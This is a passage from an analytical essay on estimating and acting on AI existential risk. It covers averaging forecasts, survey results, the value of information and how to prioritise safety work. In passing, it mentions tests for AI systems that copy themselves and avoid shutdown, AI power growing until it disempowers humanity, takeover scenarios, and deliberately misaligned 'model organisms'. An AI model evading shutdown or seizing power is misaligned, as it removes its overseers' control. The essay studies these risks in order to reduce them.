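The median is the best report under a different rule that penalises the absolute distance between the report and the true risk. In the example, a report of 1% is exactly right 60% of the time and 22.5 points too low otherwise, so its average error is 9 points. The average error for a report of 10% is 10.8 points. So 1% would be the better answer if an oracle were going to reveal the true risk and fine the forecaster for each point of error.

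The loss from a wrong choice about the safety measure doesn't depend on how far the estimate was from the truth. A decision maker who wrongly refuses to pay loses 7.75 units, and one who wrongly pays loses 3.5. The median shows which choice is more likely to be right, but it doesn't reflect the size of each loss. Nobody can score real forecasts against the true risk either, because nobody observes it. If forecasts were instead penalized by their absolute distance from the outcome, the best report would be 0% for any event with an expected probability below 50%.

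The geometric mean of odds minimises the squared error in log-odds. On that scale, mistaking a risk of 0.01% for one of 0.1% is about as large an error as mistaking 10% for 53%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units, the first mistake changes the expected loss by 0.09 units and the second by 43.

### Pooling people and averaging over worlds

The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when an analyst is combining several people's opinions. If three forecasters give odds of catastrophe of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10, the geometric mean is 1 to 100, or about 1%, while the average of the three probabilities is 3.4%.

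One attraction of the geometric mean is that the group gets the same result whether it pools its opinions before or after receiving new evidence. If a discovery multiplies everyone's odds by ten, the pooled odds also rise tenfold, to 1:10. With the average of the probabilities, the order seems to matter, since the group gets 26% if it pools first and 20% if it updates first.

This difference disappears if the three numbers describe equally likely worlds. Suppose that in each world, the discovery is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The discovery is then most likely in the world with the highest risk, so the weight on that world rises from 33% to 46%, just as the weight on Bjorn rose with each step that came true. With the new weights, the average is 26% in either order. The 20% comes from updating the three risks but not their weights.

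Defenders of the geometric mean of odds also cite its track record. In a discussion of Bates's essay, one of them claimed that it gives the best results for forecasts of complex events on both the Brier and the logarithmic score. This makes it a sensible default for pooling forecasters, particularly if they have similar evidence and their errors in log-odds tend to cancel out. But a track record can only include questions with known answers. This one is also evidence about how to combine several people's credences, which is a different task from working out the chance of heads when we don't know which coin we have.

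An analyst may need both the geometric mean of odds and the arithmetic mean. The reader who proposed the bet would pool the forecasters' answers about each premise with the geometric mean of odds, build a distribution that reflects the remaining uncertainty, and then act on the arithmetic mean of the resulting risks. Bates accepted that the arithmetic mean was clearly better for the coins, but he thought the difficult question was whether his synthetic estimates were still like forecasts or had become more like possible outcomes.

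The combinations of answers are hard to see as forecasts, because almost none of them belonged to any one person. An analyst who pools the respondents with the geometric mean of odds still has to decide which of their forecasts to use. Their direct answers to the overall question give 23.2%, while the products of their own six answers give 2.3%. This tenfold gap comes from how people answer questions about the same event, and choosing a different average cannot remove it.

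People often object to the arithmetic mean because a few high answers can dominate it. If nine forecasters say 0.1% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 9.1%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 0.25%. The tenth forecaster has this much influence because equal weighting gives them a one-in-ten chance of being right. An analyst who thinks that chance is 1% can lower the weight to match, and the mean falls to about 1%. That is still ten times the median, as it should be if there is a 1% chance that the risk is 90%. The objection is stronger when the analyst knows nothing about the people who gave the high answers, as in a large anonymous survey.

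### What surveys of AI researchers report

The research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Some of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results.

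| Survey and question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, with no time limit | 16.2% | 5% |
| 2023, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| December 2024, with no time limit | 18.3% | 10% |

If we treated each answer as an equally likely level of risk, the decision in the earlier example would have depended on which average we used in 2023. The measure is worth taking if the risk is above 8%, and the median was 5% while the mean was 16.2%. A year later, both averages were above 8%, so either would have supported the measure.

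The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about two points. This may be partly because people tend to give round numbers. According to Portfolio, 51% of respondents in the later survey gave at least 10%, across three versions of the question combined. If two in every hundred respondents had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%, but the mean would have fallen by only 0.1 points. The median is robust to extreme answers but can be sensitive to small changes near the middle.

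The wording of the question can also determine whether the median reaches 10%. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median was therefore already 10% or higher for at least one wording.

The mean of the later survey does not depend on a few extreme answers. Across the three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2%. Of the respondents, 26% gave a probability of at least 25%, and another 25% gave one between 10% and 25%. As with Bates's estimates, these shares alone set a lower bound on the mean, which here is 0.26 × 25% + 0.25 × 10% = 9%.

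A more serious problem is that the respondents may be unrepresentative, which would bias both the mean and the median. The organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey sampled from. If people who worry about AI are more likely to reply, both the mean and the median will be too high.

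The mean and median are closer together when the answers are more symmetric. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at Harvard University, which asked a similar question but offered ranges of probabilities as answers. Before the event, the mean was 50.5% and the median was in the 40% to 60% range, so for this group it hardly matters which average one uses. The audience had chosen to attend, so their answers are a poor guide to what other people think.

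The answers can also be close together. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the same question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, so the mean must be between about 7% and 17%, whatever the other answers were. The agreement is weak evidence about the actual risk because the models probably learned from much of the same text.

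### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some people distrust expected values because a large enough loss can make even a tiny probability decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a minute chance of an eternity in hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If someone counts extinction as an almost infinite loss because it would prevent all future lives, reducing the risk of extinction always comes first, however small that risk is. One proposed response is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero.

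This proposal makes little difference to the examples here. In the earlier argument with four premises at 10% or 90%, setting every risk below 1% to zero lowers the mean from 6.25% to 5.92%, a reduction of about 5% of the mean. With six premises, the same threshold removes about 11% of the mean. In the decision about the safety measure, treating a risk of 1% as zero lowers the mean from 10% to 9.4%, which is still above the 8% at which the measure becomes worth adopting.

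One would have to ignore the dangerous worlds to get an answer close to the median, but their probabilities are not small. In the decision example, the high-risk world has a probability of 40%. Even the most dangerous combination in the four-premise argument has a probability of 1/16.

The effect of applying a threshold to each world's probability would also depend on how finely we divide the worlds. If we treat each of the 160,000 imaginary planets as a separate possibility, each has a probability of one in 160,000. A rule that ignored anything less likely than one in 100,000 would then ignore every planet, and therefore the whole risk. A sensible rule has to apply to the total probability of the outcome, which is 6.25% here.

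Discounting has more effect on choices that only slightly change the risk. A single donor might reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion, which could be small enough to ignore under a threshold. But 50 million such donors would together reduce the risk by five percentage points, as much as the safety measure does. If each of them followed the threshold and ignored their own effect, the whole reduction would be lost.

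### Whether any number should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using any such estimate in public policy. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and none of these is available for extinction caused by AI.

Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, and can use physics and nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, the main unknowns concern technology and government, and nobody has a reliable theory of either, so estimates rest on judgement and differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experts in forecasting. A quarter of the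 AI experts gave at least 12%, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

A good record on other questions does not settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one of them never reports less than 1%. If they forecast different events, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% confident of showing that the forecaster without the 1% floor is better under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score. If they forecast the same events, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, so the comparison is much less noisy and around a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. That is still far more than any individual could be expected to make about AI.

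Narayanan and Kapoor also see a problem of political legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they could accept, and an unexplained guess is not one. People also disagree about what the numbers mean. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

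These are good reasons not to treat a survey average as an established fact. But they apply just as much to the median, and to the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world, so they don't help us choose between the mean and the median. A government also can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. If a measure is worth its cost whenever the expected risk is above 8%, a government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as though the expected risk is below 8%, and that assumption can be wrong even if the government never states it.

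Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to be confident about this claim too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

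Part of their advice fits well with expected utility. If the measure in the earlier example cost 0.25 units instead of 4, it would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.5%. That would make it a good choice in both worlds, and the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds would all lead to the same decision. A government that chooses such measures first can do a lot without settling what the risk is. But an expensive measure can be worthwhile at 10% and wasteful at 1%, and limiting policy to what everyone can accept would rule it out however large its expected benefit.

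Another reader of their essay pointed out that a decision also requires an estimate of what the policy would change. For asteroids, we can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of normal product development. A researcher who answers 10% in a survey may be assuming a great deal of future safety work or very little. In the example, we assumed that the measure would halve the risk. Someone choosing a real policy has to estimate the risk both with and without it, but survey respondents give only one probability.

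## When it pays to find out how high the risk is

In the decision example, the decision maker had to choose without knowing whether the risk of catastrophe was 1% or 23.5%. If they could find out first, they would choose better on average, and the value of information is the size of that improvement.

### What the answer is worth

Paying 4 units for the safety measure without knowing which world is actual gains 1 unit on average, because it loses 3.5 units in the low-risk world and gains 7.75 in the high-risk one. Now suppose the decision maker can learn the true risk before choosing. There is a 60% chance that it is 1%, in which case they keep their money and gain nothing. There is a 40% chance that it is 23.5%, in which case they pay and gain 7.75. Before they find out, their average gain is

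0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 7.75 = 3.1 units.

The knowledge is therefore worth 3.1 − 1 = 2.1 units, which is the most they should give up to get it. All of this value comes from the low-risk world, where they would otherwise waste 3.5 units.

If the decision maker already knew the risk was exactly 10%, they would also pay and gain 1 unit, but researching the risk would be worth nothing. The spread doesn't change today's choice here, but it determines whether research is worthwhile.

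In general, let B(R) be the net gain from the measure when the risk is R, which is 50R − 4 in the example. Then

value of knowing R = E[max(B(R), 0)] − max(E[B(R)], 0).

In the first term, the decision maker learns R before choosing whether to pay, and gains zero if they don't. In the second, they choose using only the mean of R. The difference is never negative, because they can always ignore what they learn.

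Information about the risk has value only if some possible result would change what the decision maker does. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk is 8.5% and a 40% chance that it is 12.25%, so the mean is 10%. If the measure is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 8%, the decision maker would take it in either case, and finding out which risk is the true one has no value.

The cost of the measure matters in the same way. The table goes back to risks of 1% and 23.5%.

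| Cost of the measure | Average gain, acting on the mean | Average gain, knowing the risk first | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A measure that costs 0.25 is worth buying in both worlds, and one that costs 12 is worth buying in neither, so finding out which world we are in wouldn't change either decision. Finding out is most valuable when the measure costs 5, where someone acting on the mean would be indifferent between buying it and not. If it costs more than 5 but is still worth buying in the high-risk world, that person would turn it down without knowing the risk, but would buy it on learning that the risk is high.

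### Studies that can be wrong

Research rarely reveals the true risk. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of pointing to the correct world, whichever it is. It gives a reassuring result in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of cases. Such a result lowers the probability of the high-risk world from 40% to 0.08/0.56, or about 14%. The expected risk then falls to 4.2%, so the decision maker would not pay.

| Accuracy of the study | Expected risk after a reassuring result | Expected risk after a worrying result | Value of the study |
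|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 8.9% | 11.1% | 0 |
| 60% | 7.9% | 12.25% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 4.2% | 17.4% | 1.06 |
| 100% | 1% | 23.5% | 2.1 |

A study that is 55% accurate changes the estimate but leaves it above 8% whatever the result, so it is worth nothing for this decision. A study that finishes after the decision is also worth nothing for it. If a perfectly accurate study had only a 30% chance of finishing in time, it would be worth 0.3 × 2.1 = 0.63 units.

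### Adopting a treatment and studying it further

Health economists separate the decision to act from the decision to gather more evidence. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should adopt whichever treatment has the highest expected net benefit, and use the uncertainty about that benefit to decide whether to pay for more research. He objected to the habit of holding back a new treatment until its advantage is statistically significant, meaning roughly that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

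*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post about Claxton's paper, points out that patients have to get one treatment or the other in the meantime. Keeping the old treatment is therefore also a choice, one that leaves patients worse off if the new treatment is better, and it makes no difference which of them doctors already use.

Suppose a new treatment adds an average of 0.1 years in full health and costs £1,500 more than the old one. If we value a year in full health at £20,000, its net benefit is 0.1 × £20,000 − £1,500 = £500 per patient. If the uncertainty about this figure follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of £600, there is about a 20% chance that the new treatment is worse value, and its advantage would not be statistically significant in a conventional test. But refusing it would lose £500 per patient on average, or £5 million for 10,000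 patients.

Applying the formula for the value of information to this bell curve gives about £68 per patient, or £680,000 for 10,000 patients. The health service should adopt the treatment now and also consider another trial if it costs well under £680,000. With a million patients, the same uncertainty would justify a much larger trial. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* describes how researchers there, including Claxton, developed such methods into a way of setting priorities for medical research.

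Similarly, the decision maker can adopt the safety measure now and keep investigating the risk, provided they can drop the measure later. Suppose the costs and benefits of the measure are spread evenly over four years, and research will reveal the true risk after one. Adopting the measure now, and dropping it if the risk turns out to be low, gains an average of 0.25 + 0.75 × 3.1 = 2.58 units. Waiting a year before deciding gains 0.75 × 3.1 = 2.33. If adoption is permanent, adopting now gains only 1 unit, so waiting is better. Irreversibility can also favour caution, since a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

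### Bates's advice to funders

When a reader objected that probabilities of probabilities collapse into one number, Bates answered with a story about a house. A buyer learns that houses in the neighbourhood sometimes have faulty wiring, and that theirs has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. They could keep the exits clear and buy a fire blanket and expensive insurance. Then a builder tells them that an electrician called Smith did terrible work. Houses Smith wired have a 50% chance of fire each year, and other houses have about a 1% chance. The buyer should find out straight away who wired theirs, because the owner of a Smith house should sell it or replace the wiring, while other owners need to do very little.

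For these figures to average 10%, the chance that Smith wired the house must be 9/49, or about 18%. Suppose a fire would cost £200,000, and rewiring costs £15,000 and lowers the risk in a Smith house to 1%. Over one year, rewiring saves £98,000 on average in a Smith house and nothing in any other. The expected saving is £18,000, so an owner who can't find out who wired the house should rewire, and gains £3,000 on average. An owner who knows will rewire only if Smith did the work, and gains about £15,200 on average. Finding out is therefore worth about £12,200, far more than an electrician would charge to look.

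Bates drew the same lesson for AI. He advised funders to prepare at least two strategies. In a high-risk world, humanity might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid losing control of it. In a low-risk world, it could treat AI as it now treats natural pandemics, relying mostly on trust and committing massive resources if something goes wrong. He also wanted funders to spend much more on finding out which world we are in, because the answer could save "potentially trillions of dollars" on protective infrastructure.

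Having both plans ready makes it easier to act once the risk is known, but funders still have to choose something before then. Whether finding out would save trillions depends on what they would do otherwise. If a society was going to spend $1 trillion on protection, and there was a 60% chance that this would be wasted, knowing the risk could save up to $600 billion on average. If it was never going to spend the money, research could save none of it, and would have value only if a worrying result would persuade people to build the protection.

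Bates wrote that for many measures it hardly matters whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 100%, since there are so many cost-effective ones that nobody has yet paid for. Those measures, like the one that costs 0.25 units, are a good reason to spend money on safety but not on measuring the risk, so his case for research depends on the expensive measures.

To find out what to study, Bates compared the synthetic estimates below 3%, which he called safe worlds, with those above 35%, which he called dangerous. The answers about incentives to build AGI looked much the same in both groups, so learning more about incentives would not help to tell them apart. Two other questions separated the groups best: whether somebody would deliberately give an AGI a catastrophic task, and whether an AI's power would grow until it disempowered humanity. A deliberate catastrophe would kill most people anyway, so he recommended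 studying the second, which he called containment. He thought that if humanity had a 60% chance or better of containing such an AI, we would very likely be in a safe world. (His concluding section instead names the difficulty of alignment as the best early sign.)

This comparison leaves out about 41% of the estimates, those between 3% and 35%. If the chance of containment is 60%, the chance of disempowerment is 40%, and the product of the other five probabilities would have to exceed 87.5% for the total risk to exceed 35%, which nearly rules out a dangerous world. But with the other five at the survey's averages, the risk would still be about 13%, well above Bates's limit for a safe world.

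Resolving the uncertainty about a single premise can still be very valuable. In the earlier argument, four premises each have a probability of either 10% or 90%, and the mean risk is 6.25%. If the same safety measure costs 4 units, someone acting on the mean would not adopt it, because the risk is below 8%.

| Premises whose true probability we learn | Value of knowing |
|---|---|
| One | 0.81 |
| Two | 1.53 |
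| Three | 1.78 |
| All four | 1.80 |

Learning the probability of one premise gives 45% of the value of learning all four. If that probability turns out to be 10%, there is no reason to study the other three premises, because even if each were at 90%, the risk would be only 7.29%, too low to justify the measure. If it turns out to be 90%, the expected risk rises to 11.25% and the measure becomes worthwhile.

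### Whether anyone can find out in time

The electrician can open the wall to find out how high the risk is before there is a fire. But Bates's safe and dangerous worlds are combinations of survey answers, and a wide range of answers shows only that people disagree, not that any research could settle who is right, let alone before the decision.

A survey can also hide uncertainty that research could resolve. A reader of Bates's essay imagined two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. One is certain of that figure, perhaps because they think the outcome depends on a coin toss in 2040. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be so easy that the risk is 1% or so hard that it is 99%. Research into alignment could be very valuable on the second view but worthless on the first. Both respondents write 50%, so Bates's method can't distinguish a survey of people like the first from a survey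 of people like the second.

Good evidence about the distant future is hard to get early. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such proxies for AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds.

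The 22 participants worked on the project for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts on AI or related risks. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

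| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

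Many participants did not attribute their changes of view to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain this.

The participants also proposed questions, most of which would have answers by 2030, and forecast how each answer would change their estimates. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair of forecasters by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe.

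One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. Finding one would make the sceptics more worried, and finding none would reassure the concerned. This is close to what Bates meant by containment, so it gives some support to his choice of topic. Otherwise, the two groups tended to want different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Sceptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, so a better estimate of one step might not change their views much.

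A 5% reduction in the gap is an average change in belief, so it doesn't measure how useful the answer is for a decision. An answer with a 10% chance of closing the gap by 12 points, and no effect otherwise, would also close it by 1.2 points on average. If it moved a concerned forecaster from 20% to just below 8%, it would change their mind about the safety measure. A sceptic at 0.12% is much harder to move above 8%. By the earlier lower bound on the mean, the sceptic can assign a probability of at most 0.12/8, or 1.5%, to any answer that would do so.

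A funder who belongs to neither group might give equal weight to 0.12% and 20%. Their expected risk would then be about 10%, and learning which group is right would be worth about 2 units in the decision about the safety measure. But the institute found that different expectations about the period up to 2030 do not explain most of the disagreement about 2100. Suppose the concerned group gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2030, and the sceptics give it 20%. If it happens, the funder's weight on the concerned group rises from 50% to 60%, and their expected risk rises to about 12%. If it doesn't, their expected risk falls to about 9.4%. If the groups' own estimates don't change, the funder would pay for the measure either way.

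These results come from a small number of people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, who predicted how they would change their minds. The institute did not measure how the answers to different questions were related, so several answers together might change people's minds much more than one would. Researchers can also run experiments that nobody had thought of in 2023. The collaboration is therefore weak evidence that we can't find out in time how high the risk is, but it is better evidence on that point than the spread of answers in Bates's survey.

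Wharton's page on Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, lists a 2025 version of the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the institute's larger 2022 tournament also did not materially move either side, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

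The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, on AI and other risks, that resolved by mid-2025. It finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so a funder unsure which group to trust would have little reason to change the weight given to each. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will not resolve until 2030, and the institute leaves open how much a good record on them should count towards forecasts for 2100.

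## Choosing safety work when the risk differs between possible worlds

If nobody can find out in time how high the risk is, funders have to choose between safety projects without knowing which of the possible worlds they are in. The expected risk may not be enough to guide that choice, because a project can work well in one world and badly in another.

### Weighting the effect in each world

The value of a project is the amount by which it lowers the risk in each world, weighted by how likely that world is. Suppose world i has weight wᵢ and risk Rᵢ, and the project removes a share sᵢ of that risk. The expected probability of catastrophe falls by

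w₁s₁R₁ + w₂s₂R₂ + … = E[sR].

If a project removes the same share of the risk in every world, as the measure that halved the risk did, the expected reduction depends only on that share and the mean risk. If the share varies between worlds, the calculation also includes the covariance between the share and the risk, as it did for correlated premises. A project that removes a larger share in the more dangerous worlds therefore lowers the expected risk by more than its average share multiplied by the mean risk.

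The earlier decision example has a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 23.5%. The table uses these figures to compare the safety measure with two invented projects.

| Project | Share removed if the risk is 1% | Share removed if the risk is 23.5% | Average share | Fall in expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measure | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5.0 points |
| Fixing obvious faults | 90% | 10% | 58% | 1.5 points |
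| Research on hidden faults | 0% | 60% | 24% | 5.6 points |

Fixing obvious faults works best in the low-risk world, where there is little risk to remove. Even a project that made that world perfectly safe would lower the expected risk by only 0.6 percentage points. A funder who looked only at the averages would still choose these fixes, expecting them to remove 58% of a 10% risk. Research on hidden faults will probably achieve nothing, because it doesn't help in the low-risk world, which is more likely. Of the three options, though, it lowers the expected risk the most.

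### A certain 50%, or an even chance of 1% or 99%

A reader of Bates's essay gave an example in which the spread matters much more. If the risk from alignment is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, extra work probably achieves little, because humanity is almost sure to succeed in one world and almost sure to fail in the other. If the risk is certain to be 50%, the same work could easily change the outcome.

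The argument assumes that success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. On this curve, each unit of work adds the same amount to the log-odds of avoiding catastrophe. If those log-odds are x, the risk is

R = 1 / (1 + eˣ),

and its slope is −R(1 − R). A small amount of extra work therefore lowers the risk in proportion to R(1 − R), which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and 0.0099 at either 1% or 99%. The work is about 25 times as effective in the first case.

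For example, a project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of avoiding catastrophe lowers a 50% risk to about 47.5%, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points. The same project lowers a 1% risk to about 0.91% and a 99% risk to about 98.90%, an average reduction of about 0.1 percentage points.

For any distribution with mean m, the average effect is proportional to

E[R(1 − R)] = m(1 − m) − Var(R),

so a wider spread around the same mean always makes a small project less effective on this curve. How much less depends on the distribution.

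| Distribution over risk | Effect of a small project, compared with a certain risk at the same mean |
|---|---|
| Even chance of 27% or 73% | 79% |
| Even chance of 1% or 99% | 4% |
| 60% chance of 1%, 40% chance of 23.5% | 87% |
| Four independent premises at 10% or 90% | 58% |

The loss is small in the decision example because neither world has a risk near 100%. When every possible risk is well below 50%, R(1 − R) is close to R, so the project removes nearly the same share of the risk in every world. A distribution with most of its weight near zero therefore makes safety work only slightly less effective, unless much of the remaining weight is near 100%.

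The factor of 25 also applies only to small projects. Suppose a very large programme multiplies the odds of success by 99. It lowers a risk known to be 50% to 1%, a gain of 49 points. If the risk is equally likely to be 99% or 1%, the programme lowers the 99% to 50% and the 1% to almost nothing. The average gain is 25 points, about half as much as when the risk is known. A programme that multiplied the odds by 99 twice over would lower the risk by about 50 points in either case. Early work in the hard world does little to lower the risk immediately, but it brings humanity closer to the steep part of the curve, where further work lowers the risk much more.

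Nobody knows whether alignment follows a logistic curve. A project that halves the risk in every world lowers the expected risk by 25 percentage points, whether the risk is certain to be 50% or equally likely to be 1% or 99%.

### One risk, many ways to divide it

Another participant in the same discussion objected that we can infer nothing about the value of safety work from a distribution over risk until we know what varies between its possible worlds. If a ball drawn from an urn has a 10% chance of being dangerous, we can describe the draw as having two stages, first picking an urn and then picking a ball from it. The chosen urn could be equally likely to carry a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk, or equally likely to carry a 1% or a 19% risk. It could also have a 10% chance of carrying a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of carrying a 0.1% risk. The overall risk is 10% in all three cases.

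The table compares a project that can only change the balls with one that can only change which urn comes up, under the assumption that work on the balls follows the logistic curve.

| Risks of the two urns | Effect of a small project on the balls, compared with a certain 10% | Gain from moving one percentage point of probability to the safer urn |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1% | about 100% | 0.002 points |
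| 1% or 19% | 91% | 0.18 points |
| 0.1% or 99.1% | 2% | 0.99 points |

With urns at 0.1% and 99.1%, changing the balls inside an urn looks almost pointless, while work on which urn is chosen looks excellent. An argument that a wide spread makes safety work ineffective therefore assumes that the work can't affect which world is actual. The commenter advised dividing the possibilities by things the project can't change, estimating the project's effect in each resulting world, and averaging those effects.

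Survey answers don't show which things those are. Suppose, exaggerating Bates's survey, that a quarter of experts think there is about a 0% chance that aligned systems are much harder to build, and the rest think there is about a 100% chance. If they disagree about a fixed fact of computer science, there is a three-quarters chance that alignment is hopeless and a one-quarter chance that it is trivial, and research may not help in either case.

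But the same answers could reflect a disagreement about who will develop AGI. Perhaps there is a 75% chance that anyone will be able to build it, including many groups with no alignment team, which will find alignment practically impossible. Otherwise, only well-funded developers will be able to build it, and they can easily add an alignment team. A policy that lowered the chance that anyone can build AGI from 75% to 65% would then lower the probability of this premise by ten percentage points, even if it made no technical problem easier.

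In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts scenarios by how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover, which people can partly change. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work, with a takeover risk of 7%. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the risk is 75%. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points. Greenblatt would put most effort into the cases in between where a leading company spends a lead of a few months on safety, or where a small team inside a company has little computing power. In Plan E, however, the priority is to increase political will, which changes the scenario.

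By contrast, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) varies factors that don't depend on how computing power is divided, such as how productive safety research is and how well its results carry over to stronger models. It compares fixed splits of computing power among research, safety and customers, each chosen before anyone knows which possible world is the actual one. The effect of a split can therefore be judged in each possible world.

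### Lowering the probability of one premise

Many projects act on a single premise of the argument for catastrophe. Suppose a project lowers the first premise's probability by d in every world. If the uncertainties are independent, the expected risk falls by

d × E[X₂] × E[X₃] × … × E[Xₙ].

The expected gain from making one premise less likely depends on the mean probabilities of the other premises, not on how uncertain those probabilities are. If each of four premises has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with a mean of 50%, lowering one premise's probability by ten percentage points reduces the expected risk by 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1.25 percentage points. The reduction would be the same if the other three were each known to be at 50%.

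As with the risk itself, most of this average comes from a few worlds, here the one in eight where the other three premises are all at 90%, so the project will probably achieve less than the average. If the four premises are either all low or all high, the average gain rises to 3.65 points.

With Carlsmith's probabilities, cutting either Alignment Difficulty or Disempowerment, both at 40%, by ten percentage points would lower the 5.1% risk by about 1.3 points. The same cut to Catastrophe, at 95%, would lower it by about 0.5 points. A ten-point cut to the least likely premises lowers the risk most because it removes the largest share of their probability. Halving the probability of any of the six premises would halve the total risk, so a funder also has to ask what each reduction would cost.

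Uncertainty about the premise the project works on can still matter. If effort moves that premise's probability along a logistic curve, a little extra effort changes it only 36% as much when it is at 10% or 90% as when it is known to be at 50%. Independent uncertainty about the other premises doesn't affect this comparison.

### Easy and hard alignment

When choosing what to work on, researchers often divide the possible worlds by how hard alignment is. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, for instance, tries to match safety techniques to the scenarios they could address. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a widely used graph with a difficulty scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P vs. NP (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) in between.

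In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) uses the graph to explain why research should concentrate on the harder worlds. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is no harder than building the steam engine was, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. But he thinks it is still quite possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program, because researchers haven't yet met the conditions that would make it hard. People can still check what current systems do, and the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to recognise.

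He also shifts effort between possible causes of misalignment as his estimates change. In early 2024 he estimated a 5–10% chance that large-scale training on text would by itself produce a catastrophic problem, and he has since lowered this to 1–5%. He had estimated a 20–25% chance for training systems to pursue long-term goals in the world, as an AI chief executive would. He thinks this danger is still the most concerning and that developers have barely encountered it. He therefore wants it to be the next focus of research on "model organisms", which are systems that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them.

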